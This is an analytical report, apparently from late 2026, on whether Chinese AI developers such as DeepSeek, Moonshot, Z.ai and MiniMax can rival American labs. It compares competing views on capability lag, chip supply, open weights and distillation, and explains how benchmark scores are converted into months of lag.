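# Whether China can produce a credible competitor to American AI companies within a few years

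## What a credible competitor would be, and who China's candidates are

Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, from writing software to answering a bank's customers. ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi each run on one. American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable models available to the public, and the level of those models is called the frontier. During 2025 and 2026, several Chinese companies came close to the frontier with far less money and far fewer advanced chips. It is still unclear whether one of them could become, by about 2030, a supplier that a bank in São Paulo or a ministry in Jakarta would treat as a real alternative to an American one. That would require good models, enough chips to serve foreign customers, and some assurance that progress would continue after a break with the United States.

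### What a supplier sells

An AI company mostly sells access to its models. The model runs in a data centre, the customer's software sends it requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company charges by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than an English word. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.50 per million it writes back (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, charges $0.80 and $3.10 for its M4 (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026). AI companies also sell subscriptions to chat and coding apps, and licences to businesses.

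Switching AI suppliers can take little work. When DeepSeek opened a test version of its V4-Flash service in July 2026, the model accepted requests in OpenAI's format and worked with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*).

Many Chinese companies also let anyone download their models' weights for free. Weights are the billions or trillions of numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight, and one whose owner keeps them private is called closed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard). China's leading open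 models are open-weight.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model's weights from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, on Nvidia chips, without sending any requests to Z.ai. A foreign company can do the same, in which case its data stays out of Chinese hands and Z.ai collects no fee.

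Some developers have started to write that fee into the licence. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell them. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million and sell the model as a hosted service. MiniMax set a threshold of $20 million a year for its M3. Lambert cautions that much of this has yet to come before a court.

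### Training, running and the shortage of chips

Training sets a model's weights. It happens once per model, over weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before the model has any customers. Running the model, called inference, happens with every request, so its cost grows with use. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips, so a company short of chips has to choose between building its next model and serving the customers of its current one.

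Training a model now also involves running it. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a vast collection (pre-training), then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt requires running the model, so a company that runs models slowly also develops them slowly. In its account of M4, MiniMax put reinforcement learning and evaluation at 30–40% of all its research compute, and reinforcement learning for M4 alone at the equivalent of a fifth of pre-training compute.

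Chips are the scarce input because rivals can copy most of the others. Developers publish designs, researchers change employers, and much of the training data is on the open internet. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, Nvidia owns most of the best designs, and Washington restricts what Chinese companies may buy. The chip shortage includes a shortage of memory. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for any one token. This design, called mixture of experts, saves a lot of calculation but much less memory, because the idle parameters must still be readily accessible. At one byte each, all the parameters together take up about 2.7 terabytes, far more than a single chip holds.

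MiniMax named high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory on AI chips, as a primary constraint on its work, and moved most of the data M4 stores during a long conversation to ordinary solid-state drives. The company reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip handles three times the traffic of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. Because the comparison changes both the model and the chip, it is better evidence for M4's efficient design than for Huawei's hardware.

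### Three tests

"Credible competitor" can mean several things, and people who disagree about China's chances are often judging different ones. Three tests keep them apart.

To be credible on capability, a competitor needs models within a few months of the frontier. The lag is the time since the frontier reached the trailing model's current level. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. That is about the longest lag that could still count as "a few months".

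Supply means serving customers abroad reliably, at scale and profitably. A company can win customers with low prices while losing money on every token. Open weights complicate this test because a Chinese model can run on other people's servers around the world while its developer earns little. Such use counts towards supply here only to the extent that it earns the developer money, because the next model has to be funded.

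An AI supplier's reliability depends on governments as well as the company itself, and American suppliers can be unreliable too. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended global access to its two top models, Mythos and Fable, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them, according to Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026). A month later, Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

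Independence means being able to keep progressing if American chips and models were cut off. The models matter because of distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Independence is the hardest of the three to observe, since the cut-off is hypothetical and there is only partial evidence. For example, TMTPost's weekly survey *【数智周报】DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码* reports that DeepSeek already serves heavy public traffic for V4.1 Flash from Huawei chips. It also covers Xing4.1-Preview, which state-owned China Telecom trained entirely on Chinese chips and software. That model has 285 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest Chinese models.

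Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a candidate can pass one test of a credible competitor without passing them all. It clearly passes on capability. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that on its release in July 2026 the model ranked third in the world on the overall measure of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it also beat the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before in another evaluator's text ranking.

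K3 does not establish that Moonshot can compete independently of American technology. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its models on an industrial scale, a charge Beijing calls baseless. Axios also pointed to the smuggled Nvidia chips that have reached Chinese developers, though it did not tie them to K3. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and money. Neaher may well be right, but K3 was built while American hardware and model outputs were within reach, so Moonshot would still have to show that it could build a successor without them.

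### The candidates

Europe also has an open-weight developer, Mistral, which is based in Paris. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, which has one trillion parameters according to The Next Web. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had come out three months earlier with 2.8 trillion. Size is a crude guide to quality, and a better reason to focus on China is that it produced nine of the ten key open-weight releases that Lambert lists from January 2025 to August 2026. The other was OpenAI's, so none was European.

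DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and remains the project of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It made its name by releasing models with open weights. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, a rival model-maker that would gain a stake in it. Its main models are R1, V4 and the smaller V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses as few as 8 billion of them per token.

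Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models and publishes their weights, with the licence conditions described above. In July 2026 it was still private but planning a Hong Kong listing. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 in October, and its weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

Researchers from Beijing's Tsinghua University started Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, in 2019. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI put its revenue for the previous year at $105 million. Its GLM models are open-weight. The press called GLM-5.2 a new "DeepSeek moment". *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) links the phrase to the model's low cost and its top-three place on a major benchmark, a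 first for a Chinese model.

Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, develops Qwen. Unlike the start-ups, it can sell its models through its own cloud business. Its smaller models are generally open, but its flagship is closed. On 4 December 2026 it released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 under a licence that allows commercial use.

ByteDance, the private company that created TikTok, has a research arm called Seed, the Doubao assistant and the Seedance video models. It keeps its main models closed and discloses little about them. In a rare exception in early December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of training, warned that developers who take shortcuts to get results now may never get near the upper limit of intelligence (王, 2026, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*).

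MiniMax, based in Shanghai and listed in Hong Kong, released M4 on the evening of 3 December 2026. By MiniMax's own scores, M4 leads China's open models on 27 of 30 measures and trails the best foreign closed models, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). The company has not yet published M4's weights, but intends to do so after safety evaluations that it hopes to finish within weeks.

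Tencent, the listed owner of WeChat, develops the Hy models. In August 2026 it released an open preview of Hy4 with 770 billion parameters, according to Tencent (2026). It announced the full version on 4 November (Tencent, 2026) and released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

More companies are still entering the field. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared three further entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch. Another start-up, StepFun, released its 600-billion-parameter Step 5 on 1 December.

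### The releases in order

DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, brought Chinese developers to the world's attention in January 2025. The main flagships since then, up to the first days of December 2026, are these:

| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, the company's first with over a trillion parameters | DeepSeek | Open |
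| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | Moonshot | Open |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Alibaba | Open |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open since November |
| November 2026 | Hy4 | Tencent | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Alibaba | Closed |
| December 2026 | MiniMax M4, 2.74 trillion parameters | MiniMax | Promised |

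The last column is becoming less predictable. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was the first of the Max line with public weights, so Alibaba opened its top model once, in August, and went back to withholding the weights three months later. This history is more exact than Stan's account, which presented Qwen4-Max as a departure from earlier, open Qwen flagships. DeepSeek now requires an internal ethics committee to approve the release of weights for any model that reaches its L2 risk tier or higher, and will hold back a model that falls short on safety, under a policy that TMTPost covered in early December.

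Closing a model both helps and hurts its developer on the supply test. The developer can charge for every token, but it also has to find the chips to produce them. A foreign customer who wants Qwen4-Max cannot download it and run it on rented Nvidia hardware at home, so Alibaba needs the capacity to serve that customer itself.

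## The three main views

Writers on Chinese AI mostly fall into three camps. The parity view is that China has caught up, or nearly so. The compute view is that America's much larger stock of AI chips will keep it ahead. The diffusion view is that China is competing differently, with cheap, open models that are good enough for most work and are spreading through industry and foreign markets. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the biggest disagreement as how quickly China was catching up. The camps also disagree about how much catching up would matter.

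### The parity view

In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Until then, most observers had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind. Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to something like "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* With what others have added, the argument runs as follows:

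1. The best Chinese models rank just below the newest American ones. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol placed above K3 on Artificial Analysis's overall measure.
2. Chinese developers got there largely through their own research, so cutting them off from American models would slow them without stopping them.
3. Dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, so China's position does not hang on any one of them.
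4. When the leader is only months ahead, the two sides are level for practical purposes, and the rate of progress matters more than the gap on a given day.

It follows that China has caught up in building models, and that the contest moves on to deploying them.

The first two premises come from Fedasiuk (2026). *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* credits the efficiency of DeepSeek-R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and counts Moonshot's work on agent swarms, in which many AI agents share a job, as homegrown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. This was a concession, because OpenAI has long blamed distillation for China's rapid progress.

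In the same essay, Fedasiuk accepts that China did not do it alone and that distillation helps Chinese developers get their models to reason. He accuses those developers of systematic fraud, and repeats a charge by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that extract American models in this way, and expects Chinese progress to continue, but more slowly, if they have to stop. The independence test concerns how much it would slow.

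The third premise comes from Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Gul places three American companies at the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese field is far more crowded, and some of its entrants are unexpected. Xiaomi, which makes over a hundred products, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026, and it was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Gul suspects that no single Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders at everything, and that different ones will lead in different fields, as ByteDance has in video. A foreign bank signs a contract with one supplier, so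 the number of Chinese developers reassures it only if it can switch from one Chinese model to another, which open weights and shared request formats make easier.

The fourth premise, from Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, is the easiest to dispute because only some customers can wait a few months for a capability. Duncan notes in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that in cybersecurity, a lead gives governments and companies time to strengthen their defences before sophisticated attacks become widespread.

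Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" also has critics. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. According to Duncan, US officials had also delayed the public release of the latest American models for several weeks, which may have made K3's lag look shorter than it was.

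### The compute view

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2025 in which China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. Many readers thought this underrated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* is the group's reply:

1. AI progress depends above all on compute, and America has about five times as much as China. The group put America's share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, and expected little change through 2027.
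2. China cannot buy or build its way out in time. In 2025 its companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls had raised their cost of compute by around 60%. Its chip factories lack the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.
3. Pooling chips would narrow the gap without closing it. A single national project with two-thirds of China's chips would have 10% of the world's compute, against 15–20% for the leading American company.
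4. Talent cannot make up the difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and good ideas soon leak to rivals.
5. The decisive years are 2027 and 2028, when AI models will do much of the work of building better AI models.

America therefore stays ahead through the period that matters.

The fourth premise rests on a model of how research speeds up. The group imagined a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every added researcher as good as the best humans, but with the same amount of compute. Progress became only 25 times faster, because experiments still had to wait for chips. A Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would therefore make very little difference. These numbers come from a model, not from observing a real laboratory, though the group points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

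On the third premise, Gul sees China's many developers as insurance, while the AI Futures Project sees them as competing for too few chips. The group assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026, an assumption it considered generous to China. The industry Gul describes in November 2026 is nothing like a pooled national project. Yet that summer CAISI had found GLM-5.2 only six months behind, within the range the group had forecast for a China that did pool its chips. Chinese developers must have had more compute than the group counted, needed less than it assumed, or made up the difference with distillation.

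The fifth premise limits the argument most. The AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s. It also expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if Washington kept enforcing its chip controls poorly. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a credible Chinese competitor by 2030.

Lennart Heim had made a different case for compute in spring 2025, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this would matter less than people feared. Training a flagship model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, while serving it to the world takes far more. Similarly, a manufacturer with few production lines can make one excellent product, but it cannot make it in large numbers, keep unit costs low or try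 out many new products. Heim also compared AI models to virtual employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them, and credited the United States with roughly ten times China's capacity. (A chart in the same article shows America with 77% of world compute and China with 12%, which implies a ratio nearer six.) Chinese models did not match American ones in 2025, but Heim's argument does not depend on that prediction.

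K3's first week supported Heim's view. Duncan reports that Moonshot released the model on a Thursday and by Sunday had stopped taking new subscribers so that it could save capacity for existing ones.

Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, updates the argument to October 2026 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers it worth more than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, the same chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments in parallel, and more AI workers across the economy.

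K3 counted against the view that the chip shortage would keep Chinese models well short of the frontier. The research firm SemiAnalysis had just judged Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Days later Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, released K3. SemiAnalysis was still strictly right, since K3 trailed two American models, but a company with so few resources had come much closer than the firm's wording suggested. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed out that export controls and the American spending race both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

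Anthropic holds a conditional version of the compute view. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, attributes the narrow gap to the talent of Chinese researchers and to their access to American chips and models. Chinese developers smuggle the chips or rent them in data centres abroad, and they distil the models and use them as research tools. If the United States and its allies close off both routes, Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12–24 months by 2028. The lead would then grow, because more compute allows more experiments and the best models increasingly help to build their successors. If governments do not act, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay a few months behind and win customers on price, especially in poorer countries, with Huawei and Alibaba running the data centres.

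Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models in competition with Chinese developers. Tighter chip controls would leave those rivals with less to sell, action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and promoting American AI abroad, which Anthropic also recommends, would bring it customers. This interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the forecast depends heavily on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Fedasiuk, who wants Washington to punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself, gives distillation less weight.

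### The diffusion view

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese developers were pursuing other kinds of progress than their American rivals. The following month Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that America would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes a China more concerned with making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building them into cars, robots and factories. Others have developed the commercial side of the case, which comes to this:

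1. Most work does not need the most capable model.
2. Customers who can do without the best choose on price and control. Chinese models cost less, and customers can download many of them, adapt them and run them on their own machines.
3. Wide use leads to better models, through the work of outside developers and the data that deployment generates.
4. Small, specialised models do not need the advanced chips that Washington restricts.

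Chinese models could therefore become the usual choice for ordinary work around the world while American ones stayed ahead at the top.

The evidence for the first two premises is good. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies that can use cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and save expensive ones for their hardest problems. In mid-July 2026, open-weight Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use.

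The main source for the other two premises is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. In the digital loop, a company publishes a model's weights, other developers adapt the model and publish their versions, and everyone's next model can build on what they learned. By the end of 2025, developers had put more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

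Luong's other loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to a task such as spotting defects. Running the model produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, and those data improve it enough to take on harder tasks. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who think small models can handle most of the steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Export controls on advanced chips hardly affect this loop.

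There is plenty of public evidence for the digital loop, but little for the physical one. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used camera data to improve its AI quality inspection, reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This does not show that the data improved any model a foreign customer could buy. Luong also describes obstacles. Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data between companies, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

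In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's operations in China and now heads the Beijing AI company 01.AI, compares closed American models to the iPhone and open ones to Android. Apple may earn more profit than all the makers of Android phones combined, but many more people use Android. Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, so Lee expects American companies to price themselves out of much of the demand in emerging markets.

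Lee also makes a comparison with Windows that is less favorable to China. Windows won because other companies built applications on it and businesses came to rely on it, which brought in the money to keep improving it. Lee sees the same cycle starting around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The Android comparison only partly fits the Chinese companies, because Google could pay for Android out of its advertising business. Alibaba and Tencent also have large businesses to support their models, but Moonshot and Z.ai do not. Lee has a stake in the outcome, as head of a Chinese AI company and chairman of the venture firm behind it.

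How long Chinese companies keep to this strategy may depend on whether they prefer it or were forced into it. Chan attributes their focus on efficiency largely to necessity, and Luong leaves the question open. Chan told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a company extend its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. A company that published its weights for that reason might stop publishing them once it had the hardware or needed the revenue more. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

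The best Chinese models are not always much cheaper than American ones. According to Artificial Analysis, K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made it only about 10% cheaper than OpenAI's model. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) quotes an expert who saw K3 as a risky attempt to escape the reputation of Chinese models as a cheap alternative. Moonshot, which makes K3, appears to want to compete with American companies on more than price.

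### How far the views conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from applying different tests. Fedasiuk's main claim is about capability. Heim's argument is about supply, meaning how many users a country can serve. Anthropic's is largely about independence, meaning how Chinese developers would fare without American chips and models. Chan, Luong and Lee are mainly interested in how widely people use Chinese models, which helps on the supply test only when it earns the developer money. Luong's physical loop is even further from the question, because it could make Chinese factories more productive without giving a ministry in Jakarta any reason to buy a Chinese model.

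The camps agree on a good deal once the tests are separated. Heim expected parity in models and still thought America would come out ahead. Chan accepts that America leads at the frontier. Fedasiuk told Duncan that, if Chinese models kept improving, the race would be "about deploying frontier capability not building it", and Heim thinks America's advantage lies in deployment. In July 2026 there was good evidence that K3 came close to the frontier, that Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted it, and that the published weights would spread anyway.

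Six disagreements remain. Few of these writers address all six, so some of the predictions below are inferred from their premises rather than taken from their writing.

| Disputed point | Parity view | Compute view | Diffusion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lag | Weeks, or a few months at most | Several months, and too small a measure of America's advantage | Several months, which most customers can accept |
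| Money | Good research makes up for smaller budgets | Larger American budgets buy a lasting lead | Low prices win users, but profits stay thin |
| Chips | China has enough to build frontier models; serving users is harder | The shortage limits both new models and the number of customers | Small models and downloads get around much of the shortage |
| Dependence on American models | Losing access would slow China but not stop it | Losing access would help to open a gap of a year or more | Distillation explains only part of China's progress, and adoption would continue |
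| Demand abroad | Buyers will come as the models reach the frontier | Buyers will favour the best models and the companies with capacity to serve them | Open, cheap models will win the most users, above all in poorer countries |
| Whether a lag of months stays one | It stays short or disappears | It grows if controls hold and AI speeds up AI research | It may persist, without deciding who wins the market |

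Measurement can help most with the size of the lag. Estimates from the second half of 2026 still range from weeks, according to Fedasiuk, to the six to nine months that Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, which the Hoover Institution published in November. The estimates differ partly because they rely on different models and tests.

Lee says that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones and get models 90–95% as capable. If that is roughly right, the outcome depends on how much customers will pay for the last 5–10%. If they will pay heavily, American companies can reinvest the proceeds and Lee's Windows cycle takes hold. Otherwise, much of the American spending has bought a lead with little commercial value.

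Chips matter to all three camps, but at different stages. During a shortage, a company could still train one excellent model every few months and reach parity, yet have too few chips to serve many foreign customers. LongCat 2.0 shows that a Chinese company can train a popular model without Nvidia, but not that Chinese factories can supply enough chips for a whole industry.

The sharpest factual disagreement is over how much Chinese companies depend on American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*, McGuire argues that distillation lets a company reproduce a significant part of a very expensive training process at almost no cost, and notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. Chan instead concludes from K3 that Chinese capabilities are real and do not come only from distillation. Both could be right about how K3 was made, but they would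 still disagree about how good its successor would be without outputs from American models, which nobody has tested.

Both sides can cite figures on demand abroad. Chinese models have led on OpenRouter, while Anthropic says that businesses adopt them less than closed frontier models. Both can be true, because OpenRouter's users are developers who can easily switch models, while a large company choosing a supplier must also consider security, support and what its government will allow.

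The most important question for 2030 is whether China's lag will still be a matter of months, and it is the question today's measurements help least to answer. On the compute view, companies with more chips will progress faster once AI research is automated, so a six-month lead could grow to two years. But the AI Futures Project also believes that research secrets leak constantly, and that these leaks have kept any leading developer, American or Chinese, from getting much more than a year ahead. Lee thinks four American and two Chinese companies might all reach artificial general intelligence within months of one another. The outcome depends on whether faster research widens the lead more quickly than leaks, published work and distillation can close it.

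## How far Chinese models are behind

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. Testers seldom dispute each other's scores, but their estimates of the lag differ because they choose different tests, and because some count from the day a model goes on sale and others from the day its developer releases the weights.

### From scores to months

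Nobody can observe a lag directly. Testers work it out as follows:

1. They choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and run models of various ages on them.
2. They combine each model's results into one ability score.
3. They take the trailing model's score and look back for the date when the frontier first reached it.

Averaging the raw results would be a poor way to do the second step, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with both problems. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI (2026) used its simplest form to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ then solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

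p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Software looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. A given advantage in θ multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI publishes ability on a scale where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten.

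On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60% of the time. But if V4 solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, which is why models of different ability get similar scores on easy benchmarks.

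Looking back for the frontier model that a trailing model matches is imprecise, because capabilities rise in jumps as models are released and the trailing model nearly always falls between two earlier frontier models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), sets out the options. Counting back to the weaker of the two overstates the lag, and counting back to the stronger understates it. One can also fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, as CAISI does. The lines show whether the gap is growing, but they hide sudden breaks in the trend, so a Chinese model that leapt well ahead of its predecessors would look further behind than it was.

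All of these are backward lags. The forward lag, the time China will need to reach today's frontier, is a forecast and can be much longer. For Kimi K3, scaling01's forward estimates were roughly nine to eleven months, about twice the backward estimates.

### CAISI on DeepSeek and Z.ai

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, the month of its release, and found it about eight months behind the frontier, on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight, and drew its trend lines from 35 models. It published the results on 1 May. The table gives the scores in per cent, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, for comparison.

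| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
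| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 roughly matches Opus 4.6 on the last six benchmarks and is ahead on four of them. The eight-month gap comes almost entirely from the first three. Two of those, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, keep their tasks private, so developers cannot have trained on them, even by accident. Private tasks can't fully explain the gap, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. The first three tests also have the most room left to separate strong models.

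V4's ability score of 800 combines uneven results. V4 does contest mathematics about as well as any model but is far behind at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles. Going by the ability scores, GPT-5.5 should have 14 times V4's odds of success on every task, yet the two tied on one of the mathematics contests.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In its technical report, DeepSeek gave a more modest estimate, that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. That gap is still two to five months shorter than the one CAISI estimated. DeepSeek's report did not include the three tests on which V4 did worst, which could easily account for the difference.

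CAISI's July assessment put GLM-5.2 six months behind, two months less than V4, but this is weaker evidence of catching up than it looks. The July results did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 44%, well within the margin of error. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, and even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came closer to Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, scoring 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%.

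Still, a different set of tests from CAISI's produced the same six-month figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran tests for SemiAnalysis that included command-line work and web research. GLM-5.2 also overtook GPT-5.2 on these tests six months after GPT-5.2's release.

Cloutier and colleagues also argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. An open model needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that began the era of step-by-step reasoning in September 2024. Kimi K2.6 needed 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure depends on which model they choose as the start of the agent era. If they had chosen GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their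 own tests, the catch-up time would have been six months.

### Hacking skill

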